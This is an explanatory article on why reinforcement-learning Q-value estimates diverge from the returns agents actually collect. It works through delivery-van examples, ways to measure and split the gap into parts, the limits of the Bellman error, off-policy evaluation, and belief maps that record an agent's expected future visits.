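# Why learned Q-values differ from what an agent does: chance, changed environments and learning biases

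## What a Q-value predicts and how it is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents use Q-values to choose their actions. A Q-value is a learned estimate of the total future reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action now and follows a given rule for choosing actions afterwards. The agent usually takes the available action with the highest Q-value. People also read Q-values as forecasts, so a Q-value of 40 should mean that the agent will collect about 40 units of reward.

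Learned Q-values often differ from the rewards an agent goes on to collect. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained agents on 57 Atari 2600 video games with Double DQN, a deep-learning form of Q-learning that includes a correction for inflated estimates. At regular intervals they let each agent play, averaged its Q-values over all the moves of the finished games, and subtracted the average reward the agent went on to collect after those moves. By the end of training, the Q-values were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. Q-values can also be too low. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method common in robot control, produced estimates that were on average 55 units below the rewards collected by a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah.

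An agent with inaccurate Q-values can still perform well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) introduced Double DQN, whose median score over 49 Atari games was above the paper's human reference level. So before judging how far to trust a Q-value, we need to know what it estimates and the ways an agent can depart from that estimate.

### Two roads

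The standard formal setting for Q-values is the Markov decision process, and a small example contains all of its parts. A delivery van stands at a fork. The short road usually gives a reward of +10, but with probability 0.1 something goes wrong, such as a flood, and the reward is −20. The long road always gives a reward of +5.

The fork is a state, meaning a situation in which the agent has to act, and the two roads are its actions. A transition probability, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the short road, it is 0.9 for a delivery and 0.1 for a flooded van. The payments are rewards. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Under some policies, the agent may pick at random with fixed probabilities.

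The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the usual setting in the Atari experiments, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as a reward now. Discounting also puts a ceiling on the return. If no reward exceeds 1, then no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state along with the other basic definitions. The Atari experiments clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training, so a learned Q-value above 100 in one of those games is wrong, and nobody has to run the agent to find out. (The clipping also means that these Q-values are not estimates of the game score, which is typically far larger.)

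### True, optimal and learned values

The true Q-value of an action is the expected return of taking it and then following a stated policy in a stated environment:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

The trip ends after one choice at the fork, so the sum has a single term. The short road is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the long road is worth 5. The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, will take the short road if the learned values are close to these.

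Neither value depends on the road alone. If the flood risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the value of the short road falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. An agent that still uses the learned value of 7 then overestimates the road by 6, although nothing inside the agent has changed.

When there is more than one decision, the Q-value depends just as much on the policy. Suppose the van starts in a yard one step before the fork, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its only action in the yard is to set out, which gives a reward of −1. If the van will take the short road at the fork, setting out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. If it will take the long road, setting out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Both are true Q-values of the same action in the same state, for different policies.

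The optimal Q-value is the highest that any policy can achieve, $Q_*(s,a) = \max_\pi Q_\pi(s,a)$, which is 5.3 for the yard. Q-learning is designed to learn these optimal values. The learned Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's current estimate. During learning, it makes most sense to compare this estimate with the return of the policy that acts greedily on the current Q-values, which is what Nagarajan and colleagues treat it as estimating. When the Q-values change, the greedy policy may change too, and with it the true value that the estimate should match.

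### One update, with numbers

Q-learning improves its estimates one transition at a time. A transition is a record of a state, an action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. After each one, the agent shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward it. A trip from the fork has no next state, so its target is just the payment. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the learned value of the short road is exactly right, at 7. A good trip moves it to 7 + 0.1 × (10 − 7) = 7.3, and a failed trip moves it to 7 + 0.1 × (−20 − 7) = 4.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, so the estimate tends to hover around 7. But a single failure pushes it below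 5, and the greedy policy then takes the long road.

In the yard, the target also depends on a learned value. Suppose the learned value of setting out is 4 and that of the short road is 8, which is 1 too high. The van sets out, receives −1 and arrives at the fork. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so the estimate moves from 4 to 4.22. This is closer to the true value of 5.3, but if nothing corrects the 8, further updates will carry the estimate past 5.3 to 6.2, and the error of 1 at the fork will have caused an error of 0.9 in the yard.

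Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. With the Monte Carlo method, the agent instead waits until the episode ends and uses the complete return as the target. That target contains no estimate, but, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, only bootstrapping lets the agent learn before the episode ends. The maximum in the formula also causes maximisation bias, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to lie above the value of the best action.

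### What else goes into the number

After the failed trip, the van's learned values are 4.3 and 5. A purely greedy agent would always take the long road and never gather the evidence to correct the 4.3. Most agents therefore explore, for example with an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action most of the time and a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. Exploration helps only in the states it reaches. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) compared learned values with exact ones in a grid small enough to compute them directly. After 50,000 episodes, the remaining disagreements were in states far from the start that the exploring agent rarely reached.

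The Q-values for a grid fit in a table with one entry per state and action. Atari games have too many possible screens for such a table, so DQN (the deep Q-network, on which Double DQN builds) computes its Q-values with a neural network of about 1.5 million parameters, which takes the last four frames as input and outputs one value per action. With this method, called function approximation, the estimates share parameters, so an update for one screen also shifts the values of other screens, including some for which the agent has no new evidence.

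DQN stores roughly the last million transitions in a replay buffer and, every four steps, learns from 32 of them drawn at random. It can reuse a transition, and many of those it draws come from older versions of the policy. The learned Q-values therefore depend on what is in the buffer, which may be quite different from what the agent now encounters.

The learner computes targets with the target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network. In the original DQN, the learner refreshes this copy only every 10,000 steps, so that the targets don't shift with every update to the Q-network.

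Some agents learn two separate parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates their values. This suits robot control, where an action is a set of continuous motor commands and the agent can't list them all to find the one with the highest value. Critics also misjudge returns. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compared the critic's estimates in DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, with returns averaged over 25 runs, and found noticeable overestimation in most of its simulated robot tasks. Separately, an actor-critic agent's actions can differ from those its Q-values favor, because the actor may pick an action that the critic does not rate highest.

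### Three ways to disagree

The value gap is the learned Q-value of the action taken minus the return the agent obtains:

$$\text{value gap} = Q(s_t,a_t) - \left(r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

*QSIM* (2026) uses the same subtraction to measure estimation error for teams of agents in StarCraft battles. On a single run, the gap can be large even when the Q-value is correct. If the van's correct Q-value is 7, the gap is −3 after a good trip and +27 after a flood.

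Now suppose the learned values of the two roads are 12 and 10, both 5 too high. The van takes the short road, which is the right choice, and passes through exactly the states the estimate is based on, but it earns 7 on average rather than the estimated 12. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all values are uniformly too high, the agent's preferences among actions stay the same. They found something close to this in practice, as DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested yet played Pong optimally. They did not expect errors to be this uniform in general.

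A choice gap is a difference between the action with the highest learned Q-value and the action the agent takes. If the van has the correct values, 7 and 5, and explores, it sometimes takes the long road at random. It then follows the route assumed in the estimate and receives 5, the road's learned value, so the only gap is in its choice of road.

An agent can make a bad choice without having a choice gap. The van whose estimate had dropped to 4.3 took the worse road, but it had no choice gap because that road had the highest learned Q-value.

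The path gap is a difference between the future states that went into a Q-value and the states the agent visits. It can be present even when everything else agrees, as Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) show with a small chain of states in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. From the start, one action leads to an upper node and the other to a lower node. The best continuation from either node gives a return of 2, with no discounting, so both first actions are worth 2. If one extra step is added before the start, the value of that step is also 2, whether the agent learned it from trips through the upper node or the lower one. An agent that learned it from upper trips may later break the tie by choosing the lower node. It then earns the predicted return of 2 by taking an action with the joint highest value, but passes through a node that played no part in the estimate.

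So nobody can recover the path from the value afterwards. During training, Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected future visits in what they call a belief map.

Their blackjack experiment shows why the path is useful. With the player's cards totalling 7 and the dealer showing 5, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed replay buffer. In the weaker agent, the futures behind the Q-value of taking another card went bust more often, and the agent stopped drawing early. It was acting on its Q-values, so there was no choice gap. The value gap may also have been small, because it compares estimate and return only for the action the agent takes, and the error was in the value of the action it avoided. Watching the agent play might therefore never reveal the error.

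### Where the disagreements come from

Yau and colleagues also list four reasons why an agent's learned Q-values may not match simulated runs of that agent. The first is stochasticity, or chance in the environment, as with the flooded road. The second is a test environment that differs from the training environment, which they consider particularly common where several agents interact, since the others can change their behaviour. The third is systematic bias in the learning method, for which they cite the work on double Q-learning, which deals with the effect of the maximum. The fourth is the use of replay buffers, especially with hindsight relabelling, which rewrites stored attempts as if the place where the agent ended up had been its goal all along.

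The list is a good place to start a diagnosis, but it is a passing remark that comes with no measurements of how much each cause contributes. The causes also overlap. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that estimation errors from any source, including noise and an inflexible network, can add to the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum, so the effect of a replay buffer with too little data may well look like a bias of the learning method. The list has no separate entry for function approximation. It also omits agents that do not act on their Q-values, either because they explore or because a separate actor chooses their actions. Even perfect Q-values will not match the behaviour of these agents.

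## Measuring the gap and splitting it into parts

All of these causes can contribute to a single measured gap, and careless measurement adds further errors. The tester must first identify which policy and environment the Q-value describes. For an agent trained with Q-learning, these are the greedy policy on its current Q-values and the environment where it trained. The tester then runs that policy and computes the value gap for each state-action pair the agent visits.

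### From rollouts to a number

Nagarajan and colleagues measured their Atari agents in this way, and their protocol is worth copying. After every 250,000 steps of training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps. It played greedily except for a random action on 0.1% of steps, or about 125 per evaluation. The games kept their training settings, including deliberate randomness in which the simulator repeated the previous action with probability 0.25, regardless of what the agent chose. The later section on overestimation covers their results.

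Returns are easiest to compute backwards from the end of a game, because the return from one move is the next reward plus the discounted return from the following move, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the last three rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns from those moves are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Nagarajan and colleagues average over finished games and discard the one still running after the 125,000 steps.

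An average gap near zero may only mean that large errors in opposite directions cancel, so the spread of the gaps should be reported too. Neighbouring moves in a game share nearly all of their future rewards, so 10,000 moves from five games give far less information than 10,000 independent trials. It is safer to compute one average gap for each game played and take the standard error of those averages. The number of rollouts needed depends on how much chance there is in the environment, which the section on chance covers. Training runs also differ, which is why Nagarajan and colleagues trained five agents per game and plotted each of them separately.

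The measured gap also depends on the starting states. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) studied teams of agents that hunt a faster prey. It drew 100 states from the replay buffer and compared their average learned value with the returns of greedy rollouts from the same states. Such a sample includes states the current policy would no longer reach, so it tests the values more widely than ordinary play does and can give a different gap for the same agent. It also requires a simulator that can be set to any stored state, which rules out most real robots.

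### Unequal units

The return has to be on the same scale as the Q-value. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its score is 1,000, but its discounted return from the start is almost exactly 100. A Q-value of 100 is therefore right, even though it is 900 below the score.

Developers often rescale or clip rewards for training. If they divide every reward by 10, multiplying the Q-value by 10 restores the original units. Clipping can't be undone, because rewards of 50 and 1 both become 1. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore also clip the rewards in the evaluation games before computing the returns.

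Some methods add rewards that don't come from the environment. Soft Actor-Critic gives the agent an entropy bonus for keeping its actions random, and its Q-values include the bonuses expected on later steps. If the bonus averages 0.05 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about 5 to a Q-value in a long task. With continuous actions, the entropy can be negative. The bonus is then a penalty, and correct Q-values look too low next to the measured return. The tester has to add the same bonuses to the measured return before comparing it with the Q-values.

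### Episodes cut short

Time limits are probably the easiest of these to get wrong. If an agent earns 1 unit per step indefinitely and $\gamma = 0.99$, its correct Q-value is 100 at every step. Suppose it has learned this value, but the tester stops the run after 200 steps. With $k$ steps left, the recorded return is $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 86.6 at the start, 63.4 with 100 steps left and 1 on the last step. The average over all 200 steps is 57.1, so the correct Q-values appear to be 42.9 too high on average.

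Nagarajan and colleagues correct for this by adding the discounted Q-value of the state where the time limit ended play. In the example, this removes the false gap, because the added value of 100 is right. But if every Q-value were 10 too high, some of that error would get into the corrected returns, and the average gap would come out at 5.7 instead of 10. This error hardly mattered for the Atari agents. The limit was 27,000 steps, so in the evaluations it cut short, the added value had a weight below 0.005 for more than 98% of moves. In 37 of the 57 games, no evaluation reached the limit.

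The tester can also let the run continue past the limit and use only the moves made before the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a rule for how many extra steps to run. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the missing part of any return after $n$ extra steps is at most $r_{\max}\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 extra steps bring this bound below 1.

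The same mistake during training does more damage, because it changes the Q-values themselves. Gymnasium, a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates termination, where the state reached ends the task, from truncation, where a time limit stops the episode. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that the learner should set the value of what follows to 0 after a termination, because no reward remains, but use its estimate of the last state's value after a truncation, because the agent could have continued. The older Gym library did not clearly separate the two.

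Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a small grid. Reaching one goal pays 50 and the other 20, each move costs 1, and a clock ends every attempt after three steps. Their standard agent treats these timeouts as real endings and has no information about the time left. For a cell next to the larger goal it learns a value of 49. For a cell two moves away, a third of the updates fall on the last step and so contain no future reward, and the value settles at

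$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) \approx 31.3$$

The true value of setting out is 47.5 when the agent has enough time to reach the goal, but −1 when it has only one step left. These situations look identical to the agent, so it learns a single value that mixes them and is wrong in all of them.

If the time limit is there only to make training easier, the learner should use its value estimate for the state at the cut-off. If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. In a pendulum-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, their agent that received the remaining time learned values that fell correctly towards the end, while the agent that did not learned a single average value.

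Endings other than timeouts can cause the same confusion. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive at speed, points out that if a collision ends an episode in training, the critic estimates the return only up to the first collision. If the car keeps driving after a collision in testing, the tester has to leave the later rewards out of the comparison.

### Four differences

Once the units agree, we can write the gap for an action as a sum of four differences. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the Q-value describes, $\mu$ the policy the agent actually runs, and $\bar G$ the average return the tester observes. Then

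$$Q - \bar G = \left(Q - Q_\pi^{\text{train}}\right) + \left(Q_\pi^{\text{train}} - Q_\mu^{\text{train}}\right) + \left(Q_\mu^{\text{train}} - Q_\mu^{\text{test}}\right) + \left(Q_\mu^{\text{test}} - \bar G\right)$$

The sum is exact, because each value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

Suppose the delivery van has made nine training trips on the short road without a failure, and its learned value for that road is the average reward, 10. With a failure risk of 0.1, the probability of nine trips without a failure is 39%. By the time of the test, the risk has risen to 0.3. The van makes 20 test trips, five of which fail, and earns an average of 2.5 per trip.

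| Difference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value minus true value in training | 10 − 7 | 3 |
| Described policy minus policy run | 7 − 7 | 0 |
| True value in training minus true value at test | 7 − 1 | 6 |
| True value at test minus observed average | 1 − 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Total gap | 10 − 2.5 | 7.5 |

More trips under the training conditions would tend to remove the 3 but not the 6. The −1.5 is luck, since a risk of 0.3 means an average of six failures in 20 trips and the van had five. Luck makes the gap look smaller here, but it might make the gap look larger on the next 20 trips.

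The policy part is zero because the van has no choices left once it is on the road. In the yard, one step earlier, it still has to choose a road. In training, setting out is worth 5.3 if the van always takes the short road afterwards. If it picks a road at random on 10% of trips, it takes the long road on 5% of trips, and setting out is worth 5.21, a difference of 0.09. At test the short road is worth only 1, so the random detours help. Setting out is then worth −0.1 without them and 0.08 with them, a difference of −0.18. The size and even the sign of the policy part can therefore depend on whether we switch the policy or the environment first. The formula above switches the policy first, and a comparison of several agents should use the same order for all of them.

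For a real agent, the true values in the middle of the sum are unknown, but the tester can estimate them with three batches of rollouts: the described policy in the training environment, the policy actually run in the training environment, and that same policy at test. With the learned value and the three averages listed in that order, the differences between adjacent values estimate the first three parts. Each average has its own error from chance, and the tester doesn't know the fourth part, only the standard error of the test batch. Without access to the training environment, the tester cannot separate the first three parts.

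### Accurate values and wrong choices

The greedy van that avoids the short road after a single flood earns the 5 units it predicts for the long road, so its value gap is zero. But it earns 2 units less per trip than it would on average by taking the short road.

Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, use two states worth 10 and 5 to show that more accurate value estimates can lead to worse choices. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each wrong by 5, but an agent that moves to the state with the higher estimate still chooses correctly. Estimates of 7 and 8 are each wrong by only 3, but the agent chooses the worse state.

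They found the same thing in a backgammon program that chose moves by the estimated value of the resulting position. They measured its errors by playing out 2,000 positions 200 times each. In one run, the program's share of wins against a fixed opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The error in its values rose at first, then dropped by half while its play kept getting worse. The program used a very simple network with no hidden layer, and such dips were temporary in ordinary self-play training. But the mechanism isn't specific to simple networks. If two actions are worth 50 and 50.2, a 1% error in one value can reverse their order.

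To catch wrong rankings, the tester has to try actions that the agent would not take. In each of a sample of states, the tester forces each available action in turn, follows the described policy afterwards, and averages the returns for each action. Kendall's tau is one measure of how well the learned and measured rankings agree. To calculate it, the tester counts the pairs of actions that both sets of values put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal, and the van that prefers the long road scores −1. The loss from the chosen action is the measured value of the best action minus that of the action the agent prefers, which for the van is 7 − 5 = 2.

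The loss is usually a better guide than rank agreement for judging decisions. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 4 and 0. An agent that swaps the last two in its ranking still takes the best action and loses nothing, while one that swaps the first two loses 6. Kendall's tau is 1/3 in both cases. Rank agreement is more useful when the agent may have to take its second choice, for instance because the best action is sometimes unavailable.

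Both measures take a lot of computation. The Atari agents of Nagarajan and colleagues have 18 actions, so each sampled state would need 18 batches of rollouts. Maximisation bias can also distort the loss, because it affects measured averages as well as learned values. The tester should therefore use one batch of rollouts to pick the best action and a fresh batch to estimate its value.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

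With rollouts this costly, it is tempting to use a number that the tester can compute from stored transitions alone. The Bellman error is the mismatch between a value and its own update target,

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $a'$ is the next action under the described policy. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, then all the Q-values are correct. It would be natural to assume that a small Bellman error means they are nearly correct, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this does not follow.

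The target contains another Q-value, which has its own error. If $\Delta$ is the learned value minus the true value, the Bellman error equals $\Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$, so errors with the same sign largely cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if every Q-value is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. If each Q-value is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average absolute Bellman error is also 1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, for this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

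Missing data can even hide value errors completely. When the van overvalued the short road at 8, its value for setting out from the yard rose to 6.2, which is 0.9 too high. But 6.2 is exactly the target for the yard, so the Bellman error there is zero. The mistake shows up only in trips from the fork, so a dataset with no such trips doesn't reveal it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if a dataset lacks even one state-action pair that the policy would reach, some wrong Q-values will have zero Bellman error on the data, and their value errors can be arbitrarily large.

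Their experiments show that this happens in practice. In five simulated robot tasks, they estimated the values of an expert policy by two methods. The first minimises the Bellman error directly. The second, fitted Q-evaluation, moves each estimate towards a temporarily fixed target, much as DQN does with its target network. On HalfCheetah, with data from the noisiest version of the expert, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, against 144 for fitted Q-evaluation. Yet its values were wrong by 50% of the average true value, compared with 25% for fitted Q-evaluation.

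The Bellman error can still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with the value error when the same method trained all the estimates and the data come from the policy under evaluation. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier studies had poor results partly because they measured the Bellman error badly. Most of these studies compared each Q-value with the target from a single observed transition, and chance inflates the result. For the short road, the correct value of 7 differs from the payment by 3 after a good trip and by 27 after a flood. The mean squared difference is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 729 = 81, although the true Bellman error is zero.

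Their own method trains a second model to predict the average target, then compares the Q-values with that model's predictions on held-out data. It did well at picking good policies in tasks ranging from healthcare to Atari games, including some where rival methods did no better than chance. However, it has limited use with continuous actions, and its theoretical guarantee is weak. The guarantee requires every state and action to make up at least some share $\psi$ of the data. Suppose $\psi$ is 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the root mean squared Bellman error, including any error in measuring it, is at most 0.01. The guarantee then limits the root mean squared value error to 10 and the loss in return from following the resulting policy to 20,000. The limit on lost return is uninformative if rewards are at most 1 and no return can exceed 100.

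The Bellman error may help in choosing between versions of an agent if the data cover the relevant actions, but it is a poor measure of how far any one Q-value is from the return.

### When nobody can run the agent

Rollouts are sometimes too dangerous to run, because a bad action could injure a patient or wreck a machine. In those cases, off-policy evaluation can estimate a policy's return from data that a different policy collected.

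Importance sampling does this by reweighting the data. Suppose a driver chose between the two roads by tossing a coin, and the log contains ten trips on the short road, one of which failed, and ten on the long road. An agent that always takes the short road is twice as likely to take it as the driver was, so each short trip counts double and the long trips get a weight of zero. The estimate is 2 × (9 × 10 − 20)/20 = 7, which is correct. But the weights multiply over successive decisions. After 20 such choices, an episode that matches all the agent's choices has a weight of more than a million, and every other episode has a weight of zero. The log may well contain no matching episode.

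Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning a new set of Q-values for the agent's policy from the logged transitions. Doubly robust methods combine importance weights with learned values, and model-based methods learn a simulator from the log and run the agent there. Zitovsky and colleagues note that accurate estimates are often hard to get with any of these methods. Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust methods have settings that are hard to tune without running the agent, and an accurate simulator is hard to learn when the states are complex, as with images.

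All these methods need data on the actions the agent would take. If the driver had never used the short road, reweighting could not estimate that road's value. Fitted Q-evaluation would still produce a number, but only by generalising from other actions. In the HalfCheetah experiment, its error was 3% of the average true value when the data came from the expert itself and 25% with the noisiest data. Fitted Q-evaluation also bootstraps, as the agent did. If both learned from the same data, they may share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

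Time limits can also bias evaluations that use logged data. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) studies robot manipulation tasks in which some attempts end in a manual time-out. An evaluation that assumes those attempts would never have succeeded underestimates the policy. The paper's remedy is to fit a first value function to part of the data, use it to estimate how far the timed-out attempts had progressed, and then fit the final value function.

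The log must also come from the environment where the agent will work. If the trips were recorded while the failure risk was 0.1, any of these methods will estimate the short road's value at about 7 and miss the 6 units lost when the risk rises to 0.3.

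## Recovering the future that the Q-values assume

Neither a rollout nor the value gap shows which future states went into a Q-value. To find a path gap, the tester has to use forward simulation to find which visits the agent will make, then compare them with the visits the Q-values are based on. Those come from a belief map, which the learner has to build during training.

### Running the agent forward

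Forward simulation starts from the current state, chooses an action using the agent's policy, predicts the next state using a model of the environment, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turned such simulations into explanations in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. Classifiers translate each simulated state into terms such as "next to a trap", so the user gets a list of expected consequences instead of coordinates.

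The user can also ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it meets a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions and simulates the resulting policy as well as the agent's own. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its own policy. The explanation lists the consequences that occur in only one of the two simulations.

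If the environment involves chance, the method can take the most probable next state at every step, which gives a single path. For the van on the short road, that path always ends in a delivery and a return of 10, although the road's expected return is 7. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object more generally that one path can leave out much of what may happen. Averaging many random rollouts avoids the problem.

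They also object that the method needs a fully known model. Van der Waa and colleagues do allow for a learned one, but its errors then affect the simulation. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They ran trained agents for five steps in a learned model and gave the result to a second network, which predicted the agent's next five actions. With an accurate model, this worked better than reading the internal plans of agents that search ahead, such as MuZero, for which the predictor got all five actions right 87% of the time. When they made the model worse, for instance by shrinking it, predictions based on simulations generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. They attribute this to poor models producing states unlike any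 in training, where the agent may behave differently.

The simulated agents in that study did not choose actions by Q-values, but the lesson about models should also apply to agents that do. Even a perfect simulation shows only what the agent will do, which may differ from the future that the Q-value is based on.

### Recording visits during training

Yau and colleagues obtain that future by learning a second quantity alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ is a whole table, with one entry for every state-action pair that might follow. Each entry estimates the number of future visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest learned Q-value in the next state $s'$. The two updates are then

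$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma \mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. The second update is the same as the first, except that it uses a visit in place of the reward.

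One version of the van's world has three states: the yard, the fork and the customer, where the trip ends. There are no floods, so the short road always gives a reward of 10 and the long road 5. Setting out from the yard still gives a reward of −1. We set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ and start every value at zero. The van's first trip starts at the fork and takes the long road, and its second starts at the yard.

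| Update | New Q-value | New belief map | Map times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, long road | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | long road 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Yard, set out | 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 0.625 | setting out 0.5, long road 0.225 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.225 × 5 = 0.625 |

Back at the fork, the van explores and takes the short road, whose value rises from 0 to 5. The greedy policy now takes the short road, and a forward simulation from the yard will show the van doing so. But the learned value of setting out is still 0.625, and its belief map still has a zero for the short road. This mismatch is a path gap, and it will shrink as the van makes more trips from the yard.

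The last column of the table illustrates what Yau and colleagues call consistency. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the table of rewards, then multiplying each entry of the belief map by the matching reward and adding up the products gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x,u} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,u]\;\mathbf{R}(x,u) = Q(s,a)$$

They prove by induction that this holds throughout training. At the start, all maps and Q-values are zero, so the two sides agree. Suppose the two sides agree before some update. The new map is $(1-\alpha)$ times the old map, plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the current visit and the discounted map of the best next action. Multiplying by the rewards turns the old map into the old Q-value, the visit into $r$, and the next map into the next Q-value, so the new map gives the new Q-value that Q-learning computes. (One printed line of the proof omits the discount factor, but restoring it fixes the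 error.) They extend the result to Monte Carlo learning and to double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and therefore needs two belief maps.

The proof has three conditions. First, the learner must store both quantities in tables, so that updating one entry changes no others. Second, both must start at zero or at other values that already agree. With random starting values, the equality may fail at first, although the map still converges to the true visits. Third, the reward must depend only on the state and action. The original short road breaks this condition because its reward is either 10 or −20. Adding separate states for a delivery and a flood, with the rewards attached to them, fixes this. A correctly trained van's map would then contain 0.9 of a delivery and 0.1 of a flood, which gives a value of 7. If the van had never met a flood in training, the flood entry would be zero, and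 anyone reading the map could see why the learned value was 10.

Consistency also lets the tester divide the value gap among states. If the rewards are the same at test and the tester discounts the simulated visits in the same way, each state contributes the difference between its two visit counts, multiplied by its reward. From the yard, the simulated van makes one visit to "set out" and 0.9 discounted visits to the short road, for a return of 8. The gap is therefore 0.625 − 8 = −7.375. The missing visits to the short road contribute −9, the outdated visits to the long road contribute +1.125, and the undercounted penalty for setting out contributes +0.5.

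But a match between the map and the Q-value is weak evidence that the map is right. In cartpole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, every step gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, any map whose entries add up to the Q-value therefore passes the check, whichever states it contains. Matching updates tie the map to the Q-values, and the check can expose only some of the failures.

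### Belief maps from neural networks

With deep Q-learning, a second network can learn the belief map, but the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues note that the random initial weights make the first step of the induction false. The later steps fail too, because the two networks don't spread the effects of an update to other states in the same way. In the cartpole experiment, the Q-network had hidden layers of 128 and 512 units, while the belief network had layers of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The belief network is therefore a separate predictor with its own errors. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map from a deep network could lead developers to make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

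The size of the belief maps is another obstacle. Yau and colleagues divide cartpole's continuous states into 162 bins. With two actions, that makes 324 Q-values, but a full set of belief maps has 324², or about 105,000, entries. They suggest recording visits to a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states, but they did not test this.

### What remains after training

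According to Yau and colleagues, a belief map that was not recorded during training cannot be recovered afterwards in any environment with more than one optimal policy. Their proof uses the chain described earlier, which has two equally good paths.

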